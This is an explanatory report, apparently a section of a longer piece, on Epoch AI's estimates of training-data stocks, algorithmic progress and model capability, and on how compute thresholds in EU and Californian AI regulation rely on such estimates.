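Because the growth of training sets compounds, even large errors in the estimated stock of data don't matter very much. If training sets grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, a stock twice as large would last nine months longer, and one ten times as large would last two and a half years longer. The main weakness is the assumption that training sets will keep growing.

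### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

In 2022 the researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 trillion to 17 trillion. They had found that about half of the text in three large training sets came from the web, and the rest was mostly books, scientific papers, news and code. They estimated how many digitised books, papers and public code files existed, then assumed that these would make up 30 to 50 percent of any good training set. This assumption kept the estimate low because it limited web text to about the same amount as everything else combined.

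The 2022 study also estimated the stock of lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, at 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. The upper end assumed a worldwide effort to record phone calls, text messages and video meetings, which the researchers considered far outside what people would accept. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

Epoch's estimate of the stock of high-quality text rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, mostly because of two findings from 2023. The first was that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. The second was that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it another two to five times. If data use grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, a thirtyfold increase lasts 3.7 years, close to the actual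 change in Epoch's central date.

The new growth rate had the opposite effect. In 2022, *Trends in Training Dataset Sizes* had estimated that language datasets were growing about 1.6 times a year, or 0.2 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the extra text would have lasted more than seven years.

Developers then passed the 2022 limit without much trouble. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, well above the top of the old range, about 23 trillion. The first forecast was based on the kind of text that developers preferred in 2022, and their preferences changed. The estimate of 300 trillion could become outdated in the same way, because it also depends on what developers consider good enough.

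### Training sets in 2026

Disclosed training sets grew roughly on the trend of 2.5 times a year until April 2025 and have hardly grown since. If they had kept to that trend from Llama 3, the largest would now hold about 160 trillion tokens, far more than any developer has disclosed. Meta used 30 trillion tokens for Llama 4 in April 2025, the same month as Qwen3. DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for another recent model, though the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with other companies' methods of splitting text into tokens.

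Epoch's list has one much higher entry, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch probably calculated this figure from its estimate of the model's training compute. The model has about 5 billion active parameters, and dividing the compute estimate by six times that number gives 160 trillion tokens. If some of the compute was used for reinforcement learning, the true amount of training text would be lower.

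It isn't clear why growth stopped. Good text may already be scarce, or developers may have found better uses for their compute. DeepSeek's case is weak evidence for the second explanation. Its corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens and its largest model trained on 33 trillion, so training seems to have taken little more than one pass through the corpus. A developer short of text would probably have repeated more of it, since that is the easiest remedy. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the size of their training sets, which may be much larger.

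If growth resumed now from 36 trillion tokens at the old rate, the 300 trillion would last until early 2029, which is still within Epoch's window.

### Synthetic data

One response to scarcity is synthetic data, text that a model generates for training other models. Developers can easily produce enough of it. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive said that the company was generating 100 billion words a day, according to a news report that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is almost 50 trillion tokens a year, more than any training set a developer has disclosed. But at the time, Epoch thought synthetic data had reliably helped only in fairly narrow areas, such as mathematics and coding.

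Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) have since provided stronger evidence in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They studied models that rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or explanations of mathematics. They first tested a case with plentiful human text and a fairly strong rewriting model. For general text, the best share of rewrites in the training mixture rose from under 10 percent in the smallest runs to 32 percent at 10^22 FLOP. A model trained on that mixture, with about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute, predicted text better than the rewriting model on 10 of 16 sources. It was slightly worse on average, mainly because it was much weaker on code.

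Their other experiment is closer to Epoch's question. They used only 5 billion tokens of human text and trained the rewriting model on that text alone, so it couldn't bring in knowledge from elsewhere. Training on a mixture of the original text and rewrites beat repeating the original at every model size they tried. So developers can get more out of a fixed stock than Epoch's allowance for repetition assumes. But the largest models in this experiment had 3 billion parameters, and leading developers use thousands of times more text, so the gains could be smaller at that scale.

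Some developers already rely heavily on generated text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the public data behind a family of open models, with 5.3 terabytes of web and question-answering text and about 16 terabytes of other material, much of which seems to be rewrites and generated reasoning about mathematics, code and planning. File sizes don't show how much of each the developers used in training, but the mix is very different from the training sets Epoch studied in 2022.

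Training on text generated by other models can also make a model worse, a problem called model collapse. DeepSeek removes mass-produced pages from its web data to avoid this. Roberts and colleagues kept only web pages collected before 2023, to limit AI-written text in their human data. As more of the web is written by AI, a count of indexed pages becomes a worse measure of human writing.

### From text to graded tasks

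Developers have also put more effort into data that teaches models to act. Partway through training, DeepSeek added examples of models working as agents. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company Moonshot first trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, then trained extensively on generated agent tasks and through reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

Epoch's method doesn't cover training in which a model practises graded tasks. A model can practise the same task many times, so the number of tokens matters less than the supply of varied tasks with reliable graders. People or models have to build these tasks, and nobody has a comparable estimate of how many they could build. Mechanize, whose co-founder Besiroglu worked on both versions of the forecast, builds such tasks.

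### Private text, images and video

Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens excludes private text. Facebook alone may hold about 100 trillion tokens. The researchers divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the text on all closed platforms. This method is very rough, since Facebook's figures implied 3,000 trillion tokens and Reddit's only 140 trillion. The researchers settled on roughly 1,000 trillion tokens for closed platforms and a similar amount for messaging apps.

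Using all of this private user text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also violate the privacy of the people who wrote the text, and competing companies hold different parts of it. Epoch thought large-scale use unlikely. Its estimate therefore can't be used to calculate how much a single company could gain from its own users' data.

Images and video are another possible source. Epoch counted an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens, a compromise between estimates of three and several hundred, which gives a few hundred trillion tokens of images and about 1,000 trillion of video. Cameras could produce far more, but it is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from pictures. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, and reports that combining them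 improved the model's abilities in both.

### Whether running out would slow progress

A developer that has used all the text can still build larger models. In the scaling law, a model's error has one part that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the training data grows. With the data fixed, only the first part can fall, so progress eventually levels off. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models trained on 300 trillion tokens could still gain as much as they would from about 100 times more compute with unlimited data. Achieving that gain would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and they thought this approach could sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years.

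Epoch's conclusions changed along with the date. In 2022 it warned that a shortage of data might slow AI down. In 2024 it thought developers would probably get around the shortage with synthetic data, other media and methods that learn more from each token. It expected companies to spend much more on these once text became scarce, since they were then spending very little on data compared with chips. Epoch based this mostly on incentives, because it had no way to measure how much such methods would help.

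Since April 2025, disclosed training sets have barely grown, yet models have continued to improve quickly. This offers some support for the later view, but the evidence is weak because most of the companies with the best models don't disclose their data.

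## How Epoch measures algorithmic progress and model capability

Developers can also improve their models with better methods, such as a better network design, way of adjusting the parameters or choice of training text. Epoch calls this algorithmic progress and measures it by how much training compute it saves. A method that reaches the same performance with half the compute is twice as efficient.

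Effective compute combines these savings with the growth of the training runs themselves:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a base year

If a developer uses five times as much compute this year as last year, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold. With last year's methods, it would have needed fifteen times last year's compute to build an equally good model.

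Epoch infers algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform because, unlike training compute, it can't be counted directly. Its researchers have published two main estimates of how fast efficiency grows for language models. The 2024 estimate was about 2.8 times a year, and the 2025 estimate was about six times a year.

### Adding the date to a scaling law

The earliest estimates were for image classifiers, which sort pictures by what they show. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-created well-known classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best one of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the compute needed had halved about every 15 months. In 2022 Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to classifiers' results and estimated a halving time of nine months.

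Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same approach to text. They started from a scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow with the year of publication, Y:

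effective N = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y₀ is the base year, and g and h measure how fast methods improve. If g were 0.3, a model published three years after the base year would perform as if it had about 2.5 times as many parameters. So the formula treats any advantage newer models have over older ones of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, as algorithmic progress.

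Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two kinds of saving multiply, and their halving times combine like this:

1 ÷ T(compute) = 1 ÷ T(parameters) + 1 ÷ T(data)

For example, if developers needed half as many parameters every 24 months and half as much data every 12 months, the compute they needed would halve every 8 months.

The researchers collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 of them themselves. They had all the data the formula needs for 231 models. They measured error on three collections of text that the field had used for years, the Penn Treebank and two from Wikipedia. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each version by leaving out a model and predicting its error from the rest.

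In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. When they pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months. The choice of formula therefore adds considerable uncertainty.

At this rate, methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. The researchers also used Shapley values to calculate how much each factor had improved the models' predictions. This technique from game theory averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. They credited 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to greater scale and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. For instance, scale contributed about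 81 percent of the improvement between a typical 2012 network and GPT-3.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warned that they had seen no gain that large in their data. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula can't show whether a gain came from a method that makes better use of the same text or from better training text.

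### Putting benchmarks on one scale

A model that predicts Wikipedia well may still be bad at writing software. Benchmarks test such skills more directly. But early models score close to zero on a given benchmark, and a year or two later the best models score close to 100 percent, so a single benchmark can't show how much models improved over several years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Three of the five authors worked at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and link them like this:

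score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is steeper when a benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty.

Take two made-up models and two made-up benchmarks:

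| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 5% |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so one benchmark has to set them. Let Easy have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. To undo the S-curve, calculate ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). This gives 1 for Model A's score on Easy and 2 for Model B's, so those are their capabilities. Their scores on Hard give about −3 and −1:

slope × (1 − difficulty) = −3

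slope × (2 − difficulty) = −1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a slope of 2, which makes the difficulty 2.5. Suppose someone tests a newer model only on Hard, and it scores 73 percent. Its capability is then 3, and the formula predicts a score of 95 percent on Easy. The index can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores connect those benchmarks.

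The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. With so many scores, no set of values fits perfectly, so a computer searches for the values with the smallest total squared error. For the public index, Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 points on the index.

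These units are hard to interpret because the size of a point depends on the assumed S-curve, so a ten-point gain may not matter equally across the scale. One way to interpret the scores is to compare them with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had published time horizons for some of the same models. The index predicted them fairly well, explaining 85 percent of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The pace of improvement in the paper corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four or five months.

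A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch's choice of benchmarks affects the results too. If it split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed.

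### From the index to sixfold a year

To estimate algorithmic progress from these scores, Ho and colleagues used another formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. When a developer trains several sizes of a model with the same methods, b stays the same, so the researchers could estimate k from the differences between the models. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta and each with four models. Using k, they could calculate b for other models and measure how fast it rose among the best ones of each period.

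On average, k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is then:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the family used to estimate k:

| Family | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the estimate would be a factor of four or five per year. They gave an overall range of 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress, so the data barely rule that possibility out.

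These figures also imply a larger share for algorithms than the 2024 study, which attributed at most 40 percent of progress to them. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability each year. Better algorithms add 0.30, slightly more than half of the total.

### Why the estimates disagree

Small differences in a yearly rate become large within a few years:

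| Estimate | Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, central | About 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 2024, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 1.8 to 6.4 times | 6 to 256 times |
| 2025, central | 4.6 months | 6 times | 216 times |
| 2025, range | 2 months or more | 1 to 50 times | 1 to 125,000 times |

The 2025 estimate of sixfold a year is just inside the 2024 interval, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but a forecaster still has to choose between them. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows about 2,800-fold in three years with the 2024 estimate and 27,000-fold with the 2025 one.

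The gap is probably mainly because the studies measured different things. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, not anything a developer does to a model afterwards. The 2025 study used the benchmark scores of finished models, which include the effects of reinforcement learning and of letting a model reason at length before it answers. Two Epoch researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pretraining compute.

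The gain from reasoning alone could explain the difference between the two estimates. If pretraining became 2.8 times more efficient each year for two and a half years, the total gain would be 13-fold. Another tenfold gain from reasoning would bring it to 130-fold, or about seven times a year. However, reasoning models use much more compute to answer each question, and neither estimate includes that.

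The studies also cover different periods, since the 2024 data run from 2012 to 2023 and most of the models in the 2025 study are newer. Developers have had good reason to train models on the kinds of problems found in benchmarks. This training raises scores without necessarily making models better at everything else, and the 2025 method counts the higher scores as algorithmic progress.

The 2024 figure may be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that developers give their best methods the most compute, and that correcting for this kind of bias could cut the estimated total by about a factor of ten. Spread over nine years, that would lower the yearly rate from about 2.8 times to 2.2 times.

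### Whether the gains depend on scale

Both of Epoch's headline estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption and found that it fails for the most important improvements. Their MIT team included Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2024 estimate. Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, also paid for this work.

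The MIT team first tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the improvements that contributed to it. Nearly all current language models use a network design called the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The team took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

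The team couldn't test everything, so it took some estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These brought the combined factor to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, and found that the Transformers' error fell faster as compute increased. Suppose that the avoidable part of an LSTM's error falls in proportion to C^(−p), where C is compute, and a Transformer's in proportion to C^(−q), with q larger than p. The factor by which the Transformer saves compute then grows with scale:

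saving ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p were 80 percent of q, for instance, each tenfold increase in compute would make the saving about 1.6 times larger.

In the experiments, Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extending the curves gave a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017 and 352 for those of 2023, the latter for an early form of the Transformer. DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing parameters and tokens contributed another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes contributed 2.6. Multiplying 352, 3.7 and 2.6 gives a total of about 3,360. The switch to Transformers and DeepMind's rule, whose benefits both vary with scale, account for 88 percent of that total's logarithm.

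On this account, a developer with little compute has gained much less from algorithmic progress than a large company has. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. If regulation or a chip shortage stopped training runs from growing, algorithmic progress might also slow.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so they show no yearly progress by that comparison. Compared with LSTMs, the same models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year, but only because they are getting larger.

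The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while a model trained in the recommended way at the 2023 level of compute would have about 10 billion. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and a similar effort might have improved LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still explained most of the gain when they altered the gap between the exponents by 25 percent, but the exact multiples are less certain.

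Their total also falls further short of Epoch's than it appears to, because they count from 2012, whereas the figure of 22,000 starts in 2014. Halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would give a gain of more than 90,000-fold, about 28 times their total.

Epoch had partly anticipated the criticism. In 2024 its researchers wrote that newer methods might bring little benefit in small models, and they tried versions of the formula in which the exponents changed over time. These fitted the data about as well as the version they chose. They estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 46, far below the MIT team's figure for 2023. A formula that assumes steady yearly progress tends to spread the gain from one large invention over many years.

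### The reply from measuring year by year

Economists use estimates of algorithmic progress to predict what would happen if AI took over AI research. Their models often assume that capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) acknowledges that this assumption is wrong, because past progress has mostly favoured large training runs. It offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. In that case, even a large, sudden improvement in algorithms would achieve little until developers had more chips.

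Tom Davidson, a member of Epoch's board, thinks the problem is real but probably small. He argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the size of the error depends on how a company measures its progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have risen about 3.3-fold.

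Part of that gain came from the larger training run. To exclude that part, the company should test its 2026 methods at the 2025 level of compute. In the example, the older methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result of that test, so the true gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models, and it would be much larger if compute had grown a thousandfold.

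This is a good answer for companies that compare their models every few months, but it doesn't work for the 22,000-fold figure, which covers nine years and a millionfold increase in compute. Davidson was also guessing at how companies make these comparisons, and asked them to publish the data.

### How much comes from better data

The MIT team ran no experiments on training data and left it out of the 3,360-fold total, though data may matter a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training method and a public text dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of method and dataset. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

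The two effects were mostly independent, so together they amount to about a 44-fold gain in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is slower than either of Epoch's estimates, which is expected if gains are smaller in small training runs. But the balance between the two effects could be different in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits more from carefully chosen text because it has less room for anything else. They also think new methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a comparison at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.

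Developers can also differ widely in algorithmic efficiency at the same time. In September 2026 the start-up Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released that April, with about 50 times less compute, as Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8 times a year, that lead would take almost four years to build up. Estimates based on published models can miss such a gap while the better method stays secret.

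### The latest scores

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models two years earlier. The best scores of models without such reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. Some of the record holders were:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
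| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Progress since then has been faster. In November Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, though Epoch AI's page *GPT-5 mini* lists the best score as 173. Adding 14 points a year to Claude Fable 5's score would have given about 168. The difference is larger than the usual uncertainty in a score, but it is based on only a few months of data.

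The 2025 paper found that the index's growth rate nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, when the researchers ran their test for acceleration on simulated data that had none, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

Other measures mostly show an acceleration too. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. WeirdML allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for those conditions.

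nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, looked at each company separately. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Some people had credited Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research. nostalgebraist thought it might simply be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, which had reached OpenAI earlier.

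Epoch's scores fit the pattern of accelerating progress. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. But this comparison covers only three models and can't show why the pace changed.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders could follow leading models mainly through benchmarks. OpenAI's chief scientist then published the company's record of pretraining loss, the error L in the scaling law, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He reported it as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity, and proposed that developers use it as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards.

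OpenAI's post gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham. Cotra is on Epoch's board, and Denain co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper. They used OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, and fitted two straight lines to the data without fixing in advance the date when the slope changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year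 after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Under the scaling law, if effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the avoidable part of the error shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. An accelerating fall therefore suggests that effective compute began to grow much more quickly, though the cause could be larger training runs, better methods or better data.

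The change may also reflect a delay at OpenAI. Another LessWrong user, gw, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and released the accumulated progress all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw thought METR should have treated this delay as the default explanation.

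The published numbers partly support this. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, while METR's line falls by only about 0.07 over the whole slow period of more than three years. So OpenAI seems to have made most of its early progress at the start and very little for some time afterwards. If the recent fall is partly catch-up, it may not last.

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of later stages of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI and gave this as a reason for caution about limits based on loss alone. A company that agreed to such a limit could shift effort to reinforcement learning, and its models would continue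 to improve.

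## How regulators, forecasters and investors use the estimates

The EU and California both use compute thresholds to decide which AI models need closer oversight. A model's developer has extra duties if training the model took more than a set amount of FLOP. The United States also had a federal threshold, under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

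| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | 10^26 FLOP | Tell the federal government about training runs and safety tests |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information and report serious incidents, with more duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

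The EU presumes that a model above its training compute threshold could pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter. Regulators would look more closely at a model above the threshold, then choose safeguards based on tests of the model itself.

Compute suits regulatory thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model, and a high threshold exempts companies that can't afford many chips.

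### Epoch's part in the thresholds

It isn't clear whether anyone drafting these rules used Epoch's data to choose the numbers. After the EU had settled on 10^25, the European Commission cited Epoch in its published answers to questions about the Act. The citation is for the cost of a training run that size, which the Commission puts at tens of millions of euros.

The Commission's research service also commissioned a study of the threshold from four outside experts, including Sevilla and Lennart Heim, both co-founders of Epoch. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) used Epoch's data on the growth of compute and its effect on model performance. It recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. It also recommended that regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most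 advanced models and review the threshold twice a year.

The Commission published the study with a note that it didn't necessarily share the experts' views. Its July 2025 guidelines left the threshold at 10^25.

### Counting the models above the line

People outside AI companies often rely on Epoch to tell which models a law covers. For example, Epoch's estimates put OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2 above the EU threshold. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on California's law, plots Epoch's figures against the state's threshold. The estimates are useful for counting models, but many are too rough to determine whether a model near a threshold is above or below it.

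Epoch has also forecast the number of models above each threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run each year, from spending on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010. Epoch varied its assumptions about spending, the number of notable models and how many would come close to the largest:

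| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The most expensive cluster of chips in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario and about $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch counted all versions of a model that came from the same original training run as one model, so a regulator who counted each version separately would have more to supervise.

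Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028. They found that the count would be much steadier if the threshold moved with the largest training run. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year.

### How a frontier model can fall below the line

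A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow, but it can also miss very capable ones as methods improve. Suppose matching today's best model takes 10^26 FLOP. If methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, as Epoch estimated in 2024, then after about 2.2 years a developer could match it with 10^25 FLOP. At Epoch's 2025 estimate of six times a year, a developer could do so after about 1.3 years.

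This has already happened in California, where the 2026 Claude models that, as Kaplan disclosed, used less than 10^26 FLOP don't count as frontier models under SB 53, even though the state's definition includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic may still be a "frontier developer", since one model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53's requirement to publish a report with each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the models below it.

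If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26, as Sevilla and his co-authors advised, it would have stopped presuming that these Claude models pose systemic risk. The current threshold of 10^25 probably still covers most of them, though Anthropic hasn't published exact figures. The EU can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or effects are comparable.

Changes in training methods have made total training compute less informative. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning and more time to answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent. Epoch guessed that the extra training had used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Using the same amount of compute for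 more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. If a regulator counts only the student's training, the model looks much less capable than it is. Developers also spend compute on generating training text and on models that grade other models' answers during reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate training text. The US order didn't, and Epoch doesn't either, so Epoch's estimate for a model can be lower than the total under EU rules.

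David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has the opposite worry. In October 2026 he criticised a federal bill drafted by Anthropic that would use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He thought the bill would eventually cover far smaller start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

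Epoch estimates that the largest known training run used 50 times as much compute as the bill's threshold, and that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times as much. So the threshold is closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. But his point about start-ups has some merit, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million, and the price is falling.

### What could replace a compute threshold

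Regulators could keep the compute threshold but move it regularly. Erben and colleagues suggested setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cover fewer old models, but some of the best Claude models might still fall below it.

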